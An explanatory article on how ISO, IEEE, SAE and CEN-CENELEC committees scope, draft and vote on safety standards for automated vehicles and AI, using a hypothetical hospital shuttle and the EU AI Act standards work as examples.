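# How standards committees decide which AI hazards block a release

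## What it means for a hazard to block a release

A technical standard is a set of agreed rules for a product or process. Committees of experts write it, a standards organisation publishes it, and companies choose whether to follow it. In the car industry, such committees have written the rules that engineers use to judge whether braking, steering or automated driving is safe enough for the road. Other committees are now writing rules for artificial intelligence. Both kinds of rule can block a product's release because of a particular hazard.

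"Blocking issue" is a working term for a hazard that, under the rule in force, prevents release until the developer brings its risk below a stated limit. The standards do not define the term, and car standards mostly contain a procedure rather than a list of blocking issues.

### The vocabulary of risk

Take a driverless shuttle that carries people around a hospital campus at 20 km/h. It has a few seats and some standing room. Now and then it brakes hard for no reason.

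The shuttle's unprompted braking is a hazard, which ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines as a "potential source of harm". If a standing passenger falls and breaks a hip, the broken hip is the harm. *Safety aspects*, better known as Guide 51, is joint advice to people who draft standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology (IEC). It also counts damage to property and the environment as harm. The main car standard, ISO 26262, defines harm more narrowly, as physical injury or damage to people's health, according to the wording reproduced on a Korean course page, *ISO 26262 용어*. Under that definition, a shuttle that scraped parked cars without hurting anyone would cause no harm.

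Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC divide likelihood into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the shuttle, these are how often someone is standing, how often it brakes without cause, and whether the passenger has a rail to grab. Removing the standing room would sharply reduce the risk, but the hazard would remain.

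Residual risk is the risk that remains after such measures. Guide 51 puts design changes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. On the shuttle, these might be a design with seats and no standing room, a second sensor that must confirm an obstacle before the shuttle brakes hard, and a sign telling passengers to hold the rail. The sign cannot replace the other two. Waiting for the second sensor could delay braking for a real pedestrian, and Guide 51 warns drafters about measures that reduce one risk but create another that is intolerable.

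Nobody reduces residual risk to zero, so there has to be a limit on how much is acceptable. ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. They discourage using "safe" as an adjective because buyers may take it as a promise of no risk, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

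ISO 26262 uses the term "unreasonable risk" for risk beyond the limit. FAME's *Unreasonable risk* (2025), an entry in a European glossary for automated driving, gives the ISO definition as risk "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The entry lists a different definition first, which it labels the current consensus: an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Under this comparative definition, the hospital would compare the shuttle's injuries with those of a staffed minibus on the same route, and the shuttle would pass if its total was lower, even if it hurt people in new ways. Under the moral definition, the public might find those injuries unacceptable however rare they were. The moral definition also contains no number, so somebody has to set a threshold or decide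 without one.

### Three places where the decision falls

A hazard can block a release because the committee wrote that rule into its standard, because the developer rated the hazard as blocking under that standard, or because whoever can refuse the release decided to do so. Different people make each of these decisions.

Guide 51 treats as critical the drafters' choice between assessing the risk themselves, for specific and known hazards, and leaving the assessment to the manufacturer, for hazards that the manufacturer identifies. A committee that assesses the risk itself can write a limit into the standard. The European committee for aggregates did so in EN 13242, its standard for crushed rock in civil engineering and road construction, which has categories for the maximum total sulphur content and names the test method. Rock above the maximum for its category fails, regardless of how the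 quarry assesses the risk.

The road-vehicle committee mostly leaves the assessment to the developer. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the third part of ISO 26262, covers the concept phase and includes a clause on hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers describe the situations the vehicle will meet, identify hazards, classify each hazardous event, set safety goals and have the result verified. This process produces an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade that determines how strict the rest of development must be. No committee member sees the shuttle, and if its engineers decide that passengers seldom stand, or that a fall at 20 km/h is minor, the grade may come out lower and the later requirements loosen with it.

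The committee still decides which hazards to include. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2022), covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which includes hazards that arise when every part works as built, such as software mistaking a cloud of steam for a wall.

Standards committees cannot block a release themselves. For the shuttle, that power could belong to a manager at the manufacturer, a government approval authority, or the hospital buying it. The hospital can reject a shuttle with perfect paperwork because its nurses have seen it brake badly. Conversely, an executive with nobody above them can ship the shuttle even when the standard's text and the hazard's rating both support a halt. The company then loses its claim to conformity with the standard, and any other consequences depend on who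 was relying on that claim.

### Who writes the standards

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, and experts join its committees through these bodies. SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) and IEEE (the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers) draw on engineers more directly. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC.

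| Body | Who belongs | What it publishes | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TC 22/SC 32 (electronics in road vehicles) | National standards bodies, which send experts | ISO 26262 on malfunctions, ISO 21448 on SOTIF | Voluntary; carmakers and approval authorities can ask for it |
| SAE International | Individual engineers, many from carmakers and suppliers | Standards, recommended practices and information reports, such as J3016 on levels of driving automation | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |
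| IEEE Standards Association | Individuals, or companies in some groups | Standards, recommended practices and guides, such as IEEE 2846 on what an automated vehicle may assume about other road users | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (artificial intelligence) | National standards bodies, which send experts | ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, among others | Voluntary; companies can seek certification to 42001 |
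| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (artificial intelligence) | Experts from industry, society and academia, through national bodies | European AI standards, including those for the EU's AI Act | Voluntary, with a special legal effect once the European Commission cites a standard |

European committees can adopt an international standard whole, and the European Commission prefers that they build on international work. For quality management, however, the Commission asked for a new European standard because the goals and definitions of the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match what the AI Act requires of a provider's quality system.

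### Kinds of document, and "shall" against "should"

ISO and IEC committees can publish other documents besides International Standards. The Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026) contains the current rules and is the first single set of procedures for both organisations. ISO scheduled it to take effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

A Technical Specification (TS) suits a subject that is still developing, or one on which, according to ISO's guide to publication types, immediate agreement on a full standard isn't possible. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent market need. The committee can approve it by a smaller majority than a Technical Specification needs, but it lapses after at most six years unless the committee has converted it into another type of document. Committees may publish competing specifications of either kind, provided none conflicts with an International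 Standard. A Technical Report contains no requirements.

ISO 21448 began as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) in 2019, three years before the full standard. ISO's document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 of 2024, is still a PAS, so a shuttle maker that bases its safety work on it is relying on a document with an expiry date. The label is a poor guide to strictness, though, because both a PAS and a Technical Specification (TS) may contain requirements as firm as those of an International Standard.

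In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it may decline. KAN (2015), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, urged committees to choose between them carefully, because an imprecise verb leaves users unsure what they are required to do. Under Guide 51, drafters "shall" consider the reasonably foreseeable misuse of a product, while standards "should" include guidance, including test methods, for validating risk reduction measures. A committee that ignores misuse therefore breaks a requirement, while one that omits test methods only departs from a recommendation, though it may leave a manufacturer without an agreed way to show that a product meets a limit.

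Similarly, a normative annex contains requirements, while an informative annex offers guidance. In Part 3 of ISO 26262, the HARA clause is normative but the annex on the same subject is informative, so the shuttle's engineers could set the annex aside and still conform if they met the clause.

### How a voluntary document gains force

ISO tells its drafters that following its standards is voluntary, so any obligation to follow one comes from outside the standard. ISO also tells them that they may not even include a requirement to obey the law in a standard.

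Vehicle approval gives safety standards some of their power to block a release. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires auditors of a manufacturer's safety work to be competent assessors for ISO 26262 and the PAS version of ISO 21448. A manufacturer that skipped those standards would have to justify its methods to an auditor trained in the standards.

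Purchase contracts can also bind suppliers to a safety standard. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, notes in its introduction that the series contains requirements for relations between customers and suppliers. A shuttle maker that buys a brake controller can write conformity at a given Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) into the order, which makes conformity a contractual obligation for the supplier.

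Liability applies after harm has occurred. A pedestrian injured by the shuttle has no contract with its maker, but their lawyer can cite ISO 26262 as evidence of what a careful manufacturer does. Conforming to the standard usually helps the maker's defence without ending the case.

The European Union adds a stronger mechanism, the presumption of conformity. A law sets out essential requirements in general terms, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations to supply the technical detail. They draft a harmonised standard, and the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product does not comply. The AI Act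 relies on this mechanism for high-risk AI systems.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered the legal status of harmonised standards in a dispute about crushed rock, *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). Irish Asphalt had supplied aggregate to a builder, James Elliott Construction, under the Irish version of EN 13242. The aggregate contained pyrite, an iron sulphide, and the concrete developed defects. In 2011 the Irish High Court found that the rock failed the standard, particularly on sulphur content, and that the supplier had broken its duty to deliver goods of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose. The Irish Supreme Court rejected the supplier's appeal on domestic law and referred the questions of European law to the Court of Justice.

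The judges held that they had jurisdiction to interpret the harmonised standard because it "forms part of EU law". A private body had written it, but the Commission had ordered and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission published its reference. The judges read the presumption narrowly, as a way to let products circulate freely in the single market. It does not oblige a national court to presume that the goods are of merchantable quality, and in a contract dispute the court need not confine itself to the standard's own test methods or to tests from the time of supply. A maker can therefore use a harmonised standard to sell a product in every national market and still lose a lawsuit over it.

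The Court of Justice of the European Union also recalled that, under the construction-products directive then in force, member states could not impose additional requirements on products that met the standard. Germany had lost a case in 2014 for doing so. A committee's omissions can therefore matter as much as the requirements it includes. A government that thinks a harmonised standard falls short can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to that standard.

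Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read "part of EU law". Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thinks the ruling allows European judges to become more closely involved in technical standardisation. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) confines the phrase to the court's jurisdiction to give preliminary rulings. The narrow reading fits the question before the judges, which was only about jurisdiction. But their reasoning relied heavily on the Commission's control of the process, which gave campaigners room to argue for a broader reading.

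Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards. It argued that if these standards are law, the public should know who the experts in JTC 21 work for and be able to read the minutes. In reply, the European Commission accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring" and said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. It had earlier told the group that the department concerned held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission can decline to cite a finished standard, but it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the drafters have followed the required procedure and covered the essential requirements.

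## Choosing which hazards a standard covers

Almost every standard has a scope clause near the front that sets out the products, hazards and kinds of work it covers. A hazard outside that scope cannot block a release under that standard, however dangerous it is. ISO 21448, for example, excludes hazards that come directly from the sensor technology, so it would not require the maker of the hospital shuttle to act if the shuttle's laser scanner were strong enough to damage a patient's eyes. Another rule, such as a standard for laser products, might block the shuttle's release, but somebody at the manufacturer would have to know about that rule and apply it.

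Committees settle much of a standard's scope when someone proposes the project, before drafting begins. Whoever can propose a project therefore has considerable influence over which hazards can later block a release.

### How a project starts

At ISO and IEC, a new standard begins with a new work item proposal. Under the ISO/IEC directives, the proposal can come from a national standards body, the committee's own secretariat, another committee, the organisation's management board or chief executive, or an outside organisation with "category A" liaison status. That status is open to non-profit bodies whose members come from around the world or a broad region, so an international consumer federation could qualify and propose a standard on falls in driverless shuttles. A single company or an injured passenger would have to persuade one of these bodies to make the proposal.

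The proposer justifies the project on a form, supplies at least an outline of a draft and nominates a project leader. The committee's participating members, which are national bodies, then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. Approval requires two-thirds of those voting. Abstentions and "no" votes without a written justification do not count, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge the quality of a justification.

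At least five of the members that voted yes must also nominate experts, or four if the committee has 16 or fewer participating members. Even if every country agreed that a hazard matters, the proposal would fail if only three could nominate experts. The proposer can then ask for one more ballot, lasting four weeks, to find the missing experts, and the management board can relax the minimum if very few countries have the necessary knowledge.

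The experts can widen the scope to add a hazard while they draft, but they need consensus among themselves and another two-thirds vote of the committee. If the committee divides a project into parts, anything outside the original scope needs a new proposal.

According to IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) PAR Submitter Guidance*, a project authorisation request (PAR) states what an IEEE standard will cover, what it should achieve and what problem it solves, and no project can start until the IEEE Standards Board approves the request. Any member of the IEEE Standards Association can submit a PAR, as IEEE SA's *PARs, the PAR Form & Continuous Processing* explains, but one of IEEE's standards committees has to back it.

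The New Standards Committee (NesCom) reviews each request on the Board's behalf. It must ensure that the project fits IEEE's purpose, that the right part of IEEE runs it and that interested parties have a voice, under the bylaws in IEEE SA's *Role of New Standards Committee (NesCom)* (2024). According to IEEE SA's *Tips for NesCom Reviewers* (2024), reviewers should also check that words such as "high" and "low" have numbers attached. But reviewers need not be experts in the subject, and it is not their role to evaluate the safety considerations behind a choice of terminology. If a request defined "obstacle" so that a child lying in the road did not count, a reviewer could ask for clarification, but it would be up to the project's own experts to correct the definition.

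The scope of each SAE technical committee defines its field of work. Under SAE International's *Technical Committee Guidelines* (1998), a committee whose project overlapped another's field had to get the other committee's review and approval before publication. SAE set up a new committee only for a major new area that no existing committee could take on. These rules may not describe SAE's present procedure, since it withdrew the 2014 version of the guidelines in 2016.

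### Members' proposals and government mandates

All three procedures depend on somebody wanting the standard. Hallensleben (2025), who chaired the European AI committee JTC 21 when he wrote *Generative AI and international standardization*, describes this as bottom-up work in which experts propose a standard when enough organisations, usually companies, see value in it. He adds that full-time standards experts at large companies know the procedures best and find it easier to advance their employers' aims. Under this system, someone will sponsor a standard fairly quickly if the hazard loses companies customers, but a standard for a hazard that mainly affects bystanders may take longer.

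In the European Union, the Commission can start work on a standard by sending CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, often called a mandate. The European Parliament's *European standardisation* (2015), a summary of a Commission report, attributes about 20% of European standards and related documents to such requests. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the Commission sets the deadline and the requirements for the content. The standards organisation has one month to accept or refuse, and only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide. The regulation also requires European standards organisations to encourage consumer, environmental and social groups to take part when new work is proposed, but these groups have no vote on the request. The procedure may change because the Commission is reviewing the regulation as part of a planned "European product act", according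 to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

A mandate can settle much of this choice in advance, as the request for the AI Act does. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including risk management (for which JTC 21 is drafting prEN 18228), data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It asks for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. ISO 26262, which car engineers use, does not cover fundamental rights, so if the shuttle's booking software turned patients away because of their ethnicity, that would not count as harm under the standard.

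A mandate can also draw a committee's work away from subjects it omits. Hallensleben reports that the Commission drafted its first AI request in 2022, before generative AI appeared in the draft law, and issued it in 2023 without mentioning generative AI. When he wrote in late 2024, JTC 21 had more than 40 work items, none of them on the specifics of generative AI. The 2025 request replaced the earlier one but kept the same list of subjects.

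The mandate was only part of the cause. ISO and IEC's own AI committee, SC 42, works without one, and Hallensleben found that it had no drafts on generative AI either. He also blames the speed of the technology and the reluctance of AI companies to spare their engineers. A year later, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) listed at least three SC 42 projects on generative AI, one of them guidance on addressing its risks. But in Europe, the technical board that oversees JTC 21 had just postponed every new proposal not directly linked to the mandate, though it acknowledged that some met market needs. The pause was to last until the public consultation on the mandated standards was over and the responsible working group had dealt with the comments.

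The Commission's 2025 decision gave CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks, until 31 August, to finish work that was already late. In November, the working group on data quality and bias was still expecting its working drafts. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the mandated standards. Experts working to meet the Commission's deadline have little time for hazards that the Commission did not list.

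### What the car standards leave out

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions of safety-related electrical and electronic systems, including the way these systems interact. It excludes fire, smoke, electric shock, radiation and similar hazards unless such a malfunction directly causes them. For example, it covers a fire in a shuttle's battery if the charging controller failed to cut the current, but not if the cause was a chemical defect in a cell.

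ISO (2018) also excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system works when nothing has failed. A camera that was never good enough to pick out a pedestrian in heavy rain has not malfunctioned when it misses one, so the standard does not cover that hazard.

That camera falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards from two kinds of insufficiency. The specification may be inadequate, for instance if it doesn't require the shuttle to give way to ambulances. Or the system may perform too poorly, as this camera does in the rain. The standard applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings that comes from complex sensors and software. It covers vehicles in series production, so a one-off research shuttle would be outside its scope.

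The 2022 scope includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excludes feature abuse, which it defines as deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A driver who overestimates a lane-keeping system and looks at a phone is misusing it in a foreseeable way. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the sensor that checks for hands is harder to classify, because it deliberately violates the intended use but anyone who designs such a sensor can foresee it. If the developer classifies it as abuse, the standard does not require a better sensor.

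The standard is also "not intended" for functions of existing systems whose design and testing methods are already well established and well trusted. ISO gives airbags and dynamic stability control as examples. This exclusion saves engineers from repeating work on familiar technology, but the clause contains no test for when a method has become well trusted. Adaptive cruise control, for example, is a basic form of driving automation, which the scope includes, but it has been on sale since the 1990s, so its maker could also present it as an existing function with well-trusted tests.

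The next edition may keep these exclusions. A revision of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and the scope ISO registered for it repeats all of them.

### A priority that a committee explained

None of these ISO clauses gives a reason for its exclusions. SAE did give a reason for the exclusions in J2980, its recommended practice for assigning the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) that ISO 26262 requires.

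The first edition of SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2015) presents a method and example results. It focuses on systems that control the vehicle's motion, such as brakes and steering, and covers only collision-related hazards in passenger cars weighing up to 3.5 tonnes. The scope gives no reasons for these limits.

SAE International's 2018 edition kept the limits and added an explanation. Motion control systems can create hazards that "generally have higher ASIL ratings" than those from other systems, so the Functional Safety Committee gave motion control priority and covered only those systems. The 2023 edition repeats this reason but drops the weight limit and the restriction to passenger cars. SAE does not explain that change in the scope, but the likely reason is that ISO had by then extended ISO 26262 to heavier vehicles.

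The committee was deciding where to spend its effort, and it was sensible to rank subjects by how severe engineers tend to rate them. But the scope gives no figures for the ranking, and the word "generally" allows for exceptions. An airbag that inflates at motorway speed is a serious hazard, but J2980 does not cover it because airbags do not control the vehicle's motion.

SAE J2980's limit to collisions matters more for the shuttle. If the shuttle brakes without cause, a car may run into the back of it, which J2980 covers. A standing passenger may also fall and break a hip, but that harm appears to be outside J2980 because it doesn't involve a collision. The fall can still block the release because ISO 26262 covers accidents with or without a collision, but the shuttle's engineers have to rate it without SAE's worked examples.

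### An altered road sign

Excluding a hazard from one standard does little harm when another standard covers it. For example, security threats to vehicles have their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which contains requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from concept to decommissioning.

Suppose a car with a camera that reads speed limits passes a school at 80 km/h because it registered the limit as 80 instead of 30. The danger to the children is the same whatever caused the error, but the cause determines which standard applies.

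| Why the car registers a limit of 80 | Standard that covers the hazard |
|---|---|
| A failed chip corrupts the reading | ISO 26262 |
| Sun and dirt have changed how the sign looks | ISO 21448 |
| An intruder changes the data over the car's mobile connection | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Somebody has put tape on the sign to fool cars | Open to argument |

ISO 26262 does not cover a car misreading a road sign that someone has altered with tape, because the camera, chip and software are all working as built. ISO 21448 covers performance insufficiencies in complex sensor systems, such as misreading a sign, but it excludes cybersecurity threats, and the tape is a deliberate attack. Its exclusion for feature abuse does not apply, because the person who applied the tape is not using the car.

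The tape arguably belongs under ISO/SAE 21434. The standard defines an asset as anything of value, and notes that compromising an asset's security properties can lead to damage. The speed limit stored in the car is such an asset, and the tape has compromised its accuracy. The standard defines attack feasibility only by how easily someone can carry out a set of actions, which need not involve a computer.

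The argument against covering road-sign attacks is that the sign is outside the vehicle and the attacker does not touch the car. The *ISO SAE 21434 FAQ* from Cybellum, which sells car-security software, explains that the standard covers only components inside the vehicle or on its perimeter. Engineers may consider systems beyond the perimeter, but those systems are out of scope.

The case for including the tape is stronger, because the camera is on the perimeter and the false information enters through it, but neither text requires that reading. The SOTIF engineers can classify the tape as an attack while the security engineers classify it as a problem with a road sign, and each group can cite a scope clause. The carmaker could then claim conformity with all three standards even though nobody had assessed the hazard.

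The wording of ISO 21448 explains this better than poor contact between organisations, since the same ISO subcommittee is responsible for all three standards and shares the security one with SAE. ISO 21448 excludes "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series", so a fault is out of scope only if ISO 26262 covers it. But it excludes "cybersecurity threats" whether or not another standard covers them. If the drafters had written "cybersecurity threats covered by ISO/SAE 21434", which was already in print, ISO 21448 would have covered the taped sign whenever the security standard did not apply.

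### Recognising a gap

An exclusion that does not name another standard is worth checking, as is any boundary that depends on motive. Dirt, casual vandalism and deliberate sabotage could all leave the same marks on a sign, and engineers could not tell the cause from the camera's recordings. The software might need the same improvement in each case, but the engineers would look for the requirement in different documents.

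A standard can also exclude older systems by date. ISO/SAE 21434 applies to systems whose development or modification began after its publication in August 2021. A camera that a supplier designed in 2019 and has not changed since is outside its scope, even in a car built today.

Gaps between the standards' scopes usually show up in a company's hazard lists. A manager can take one incident, such as the taped sign, and ask the functional-safety, SOTIF and security teams to show where they recorded it. If each team has marked it as another team's responsibility or has no entry for it, none of them is covering the hazard.

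In its standardisation request for AI, the European Commission requires each harmonised standard to include an annex listing any relevant legal requirements that the standard covers only in part or not at all. A provider can then look elsewhere for ways to meet those requirements. But the annex compares the standard only with the AI Act, so it will not list hazards that the Act does not address.

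## Drafting, objecting and voting

After a committee approves a project and its scope, a working group starts drafting the text. Suppose an ISO group is writing a standard for low-speed passenger shuttles, and an expert who knows about the falls on the hospital campus proposes this requirement: "The vehicle shall not brake harder than 1.5 m/s² while a passenger is standing, except to avoid a collision." Both the standard and the number are hypothetical. The requirement would directly create a blocking issue, because a shuttle that exceeded the limit could not conform, even if its maker had rated falls as low in severity.

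Suppose also that several companies with experts in the group sell shuttles that cannot tell whether anyone is standing. Those companies can try to change the sentence in the working group, through comments from national bodies, or by persuading enough countries to vote against the whole draft.

### Comments and what they can do to a "shall"

The experts in an ISO working group speak for themselves, not for their national bodies, and do not vote. The convenor, who chairs the group, judges whether they have reached consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so it need not be unanimous. One expert who keeps objecting cannot veto the braking limit in a shuttle standard, but several manufacturers probably can, because the convenor would find it hard to argue that shuttle makers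 are not an important interest.

The next version, the committee draft, goes to the national bodies. Each one consults a "mirror committee" of experts from its own country and sends back comments on a standard form, giving the clause number, the reason for the objection and its preferred wording. The working group then accepts or rejects each comment and records its answer.

The manufacturers might comment that existing shuttles lack the necessary sensor, and that nobody has published tests to support 1.5 m/s². The second point could well be right, and a group with no data to support its number has good reason to concede. It can concede in several ways that are worded similarly but have different effects on a shuttle that brakes at 3 m/s² with people standing.

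| What the group does with the sentence | Does the shuttle conform? |
|---|---|
| Keeps the requirement and the number | No |
| Changes "shall" to "should" | Yes, because the maker may decline a recommendation |
| Moves the limit to a note or an informative annex | Yes |
| Writes "The manufacturer shall specify a maximum deceleration" | Yes, if the manufacturer specified 3 m/s² or more |

The last change is the hardest to notice because the word "shall" stays in the text. The number of requirements stays the same from one draft to the next, but the company, not the committee, then decides what blocks a release.

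### Counting the votes

Once the committee is satisfied with the text, it sends an enquiry draft to all of ISO's national bodies for a ballot of about three months. Translation can add two more months. For a planned standard on logging in AI systems, ETUC reported that ISO registered the draft on 17 September 2025 and scheduled the ballot to open on 18 November.

Under ISO/IEC rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Suppose 20 participating members vote and nobody else does. If 14 are in favour and 6 against, the draft meets the first condition, since two-thirds of 20 is just over 13, but fails the second because 30% oppose it. If 15 are in favour and 5 against, it passes because exactly a quarter oppose it.

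As in the vote on a new project, abstentions and unexplained "no" votes do not count. If two of the six opponents gave no reasons, the result would become 14 to 4 and the draft would pass. If only one gave no reasons, the draft would still fail, because 5 of 19 votes would be against it. Countries outside the committee can also vote, and their votes count towards the second test. If two of them voted "no", the draft that passed 15 to 5 would fail, because 7 of 22 votes would be negative.

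Countries vote on the whole document, so a national body that objects only to the braking limit has to vote against the entire standard or let the limit pass. It can't attach conditions to a "yes" vote, but it can vote "no" and name the change that would win its support. This gives a small group of countries bargaining power. A project leader facing a vote of 14 to 6 needs only one of the six to switch, and changing one "shall" to a "should" may be the easiest way to get that vote.

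When an enquiry draft passes and the committee makes no technical changes, ISO can publish it without another ballot. Otherwise, members vote on a final draft, which must pass the same two tests. The committee holds any technical objections to the final draft until the next revision.

At IEEE, individuals or companies sign up for a ballot group to vote on the draft. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote for or against must approve. If all 20 members of a group voted for or against, the draft would fail at 14 to 6 and pass at 15 to 5, as in the ISO committee. The working group must respond to the comments. If it changes the text, it sends voters the changes and the unresolved objections so they can reconsider. The IEEE Standards Board then decides whether to approve the standard.

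At SAE International, committee members vote as individual engineers, and a council above the committee reviews the result. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits SAE, describes consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity.

In Europe, CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) set the procedure. A draft European Standard goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then a formal vote. The vote takes account of population, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's. If the standard is approved, every member must adopt it nationally, including those that voted against it.

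| Organisation | Who votes | What a draft needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | National bodies | Two-thirds of participating members voting in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| IEEE | Individuals or companies in a ballot group | 75% of ballots returned, and 75% approval among votes for and against |
| SAE International | Individual committee members | Substantial agreement, beyond a simple majority |
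| CEN-CENELEC | National bodies | 55% of votes cast, from countries with 65% of the voting members' population |

CEN's *Voting policy* and CENELEC's *Voting Policy* both require "double counting" of votes on standards that the European Commission has requested. The first count includes all members, and the second includes only "Blue-type" members, the bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area. The British body, BSI, still belongs to CEN and CENELEC and helps to write Europe's AI standards, but the second count excludes its vote. The rule applies to project approval, the enquiry and the formal vote.

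### AI standards without a formal vote

Normally, the working group resolves the comments it receives during the enquiry, and members then hold a formal vote on the corrected text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21, the European AI committee, to publish the draft of a delayed AI standard without the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. CEN and CENELEC said that JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication.

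The boards also asked for a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026 and called the package exceptional and temporary. According to ETUC, some JTC 21 experts raised concerns, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them.

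ISO's own shortcut also allows publication after a single successful ballot. But if an ISO committee receives a good comment on a draft that has passed, it can still accept the comment, change the text and hold the final ballot. Under the October measure, the boards decided in advance to defer comments.

If a consumer group notices during the enquiry that a draft on AI risk management omits a hazard to children, the working group could add it before the formal vote under the normal procedure. Under the new one, the consumer group would have to persuade national bodies to vote against the whole draft, or accept a first edition without the hazard. If the Commission cites that edition, companies can rely on it for the presumption of conformity until a better one replaces it. Avoiding this might justify delaying a standard by six months, though providers who need guidance would disagree.

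The measure also stops companies that object to a strict requirement (a "shall") in the enquiry draft from getting the working group to soften it before the formal vote. Because much depends on who wrote the draft, membership of the small drafting group matters more than a seat in the working group.

The first draft to benefit was prEN 18286, on quality management. The working group had agreed its text unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. A draft on the quality and governance of datasets followed in November, according to CEN-CENELEC's annual report for 2025. But according to ETUC's November newsletter, a working draft of the dataset standard was still expected in December. Unless the drafting went remarkably fast, one of these dates is wrong.

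The deadline that justified the hurry soon became less firm. On 19 November 2025, about five weeks after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed linking the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the availability of support such as harmonised standards (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, December 2025).

### Who takes part

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that later complained to the European Ombudsman, tried to build one for *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom other members described as taking part, and added a few names from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143 people.

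| Affiliation in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55%. Just under a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Euronews (2025) reported at least three from Google, but Corporate Europe Observatory counted one current employee and two who had recently left.

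The Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts take part, so the sample leaves out at least 57 people. In a committee of exactly 200, the true share working for companies or consultancies would be 39% if none of the missing 57 did and 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in who reports their membership online. That seems too confident, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does.

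The European Commission cited a different count in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, according to the results. The Commission gave no response rate, and the full results are on an internal platform. In January 2025 the Commission had itself acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

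The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. A self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on the questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would put the same person under consultancies. Experts do not have to declare publicly who pays them, so neither count can show how many independents work for AI companies.

National committees may matter more than the European one, because the national bodies cast the votes. Civil society made up 4% of the French AI committee by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and two of the 89 members of the British one. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. A company with offices in several countries can join each country's committee. An anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions at a meeting, then realising that they all had the same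 line manager.

Long membership lists can also overstate how many people take part. An officer on one national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. This favours whoever can pay someone to attend every meeting, and most experts cover their own travel.

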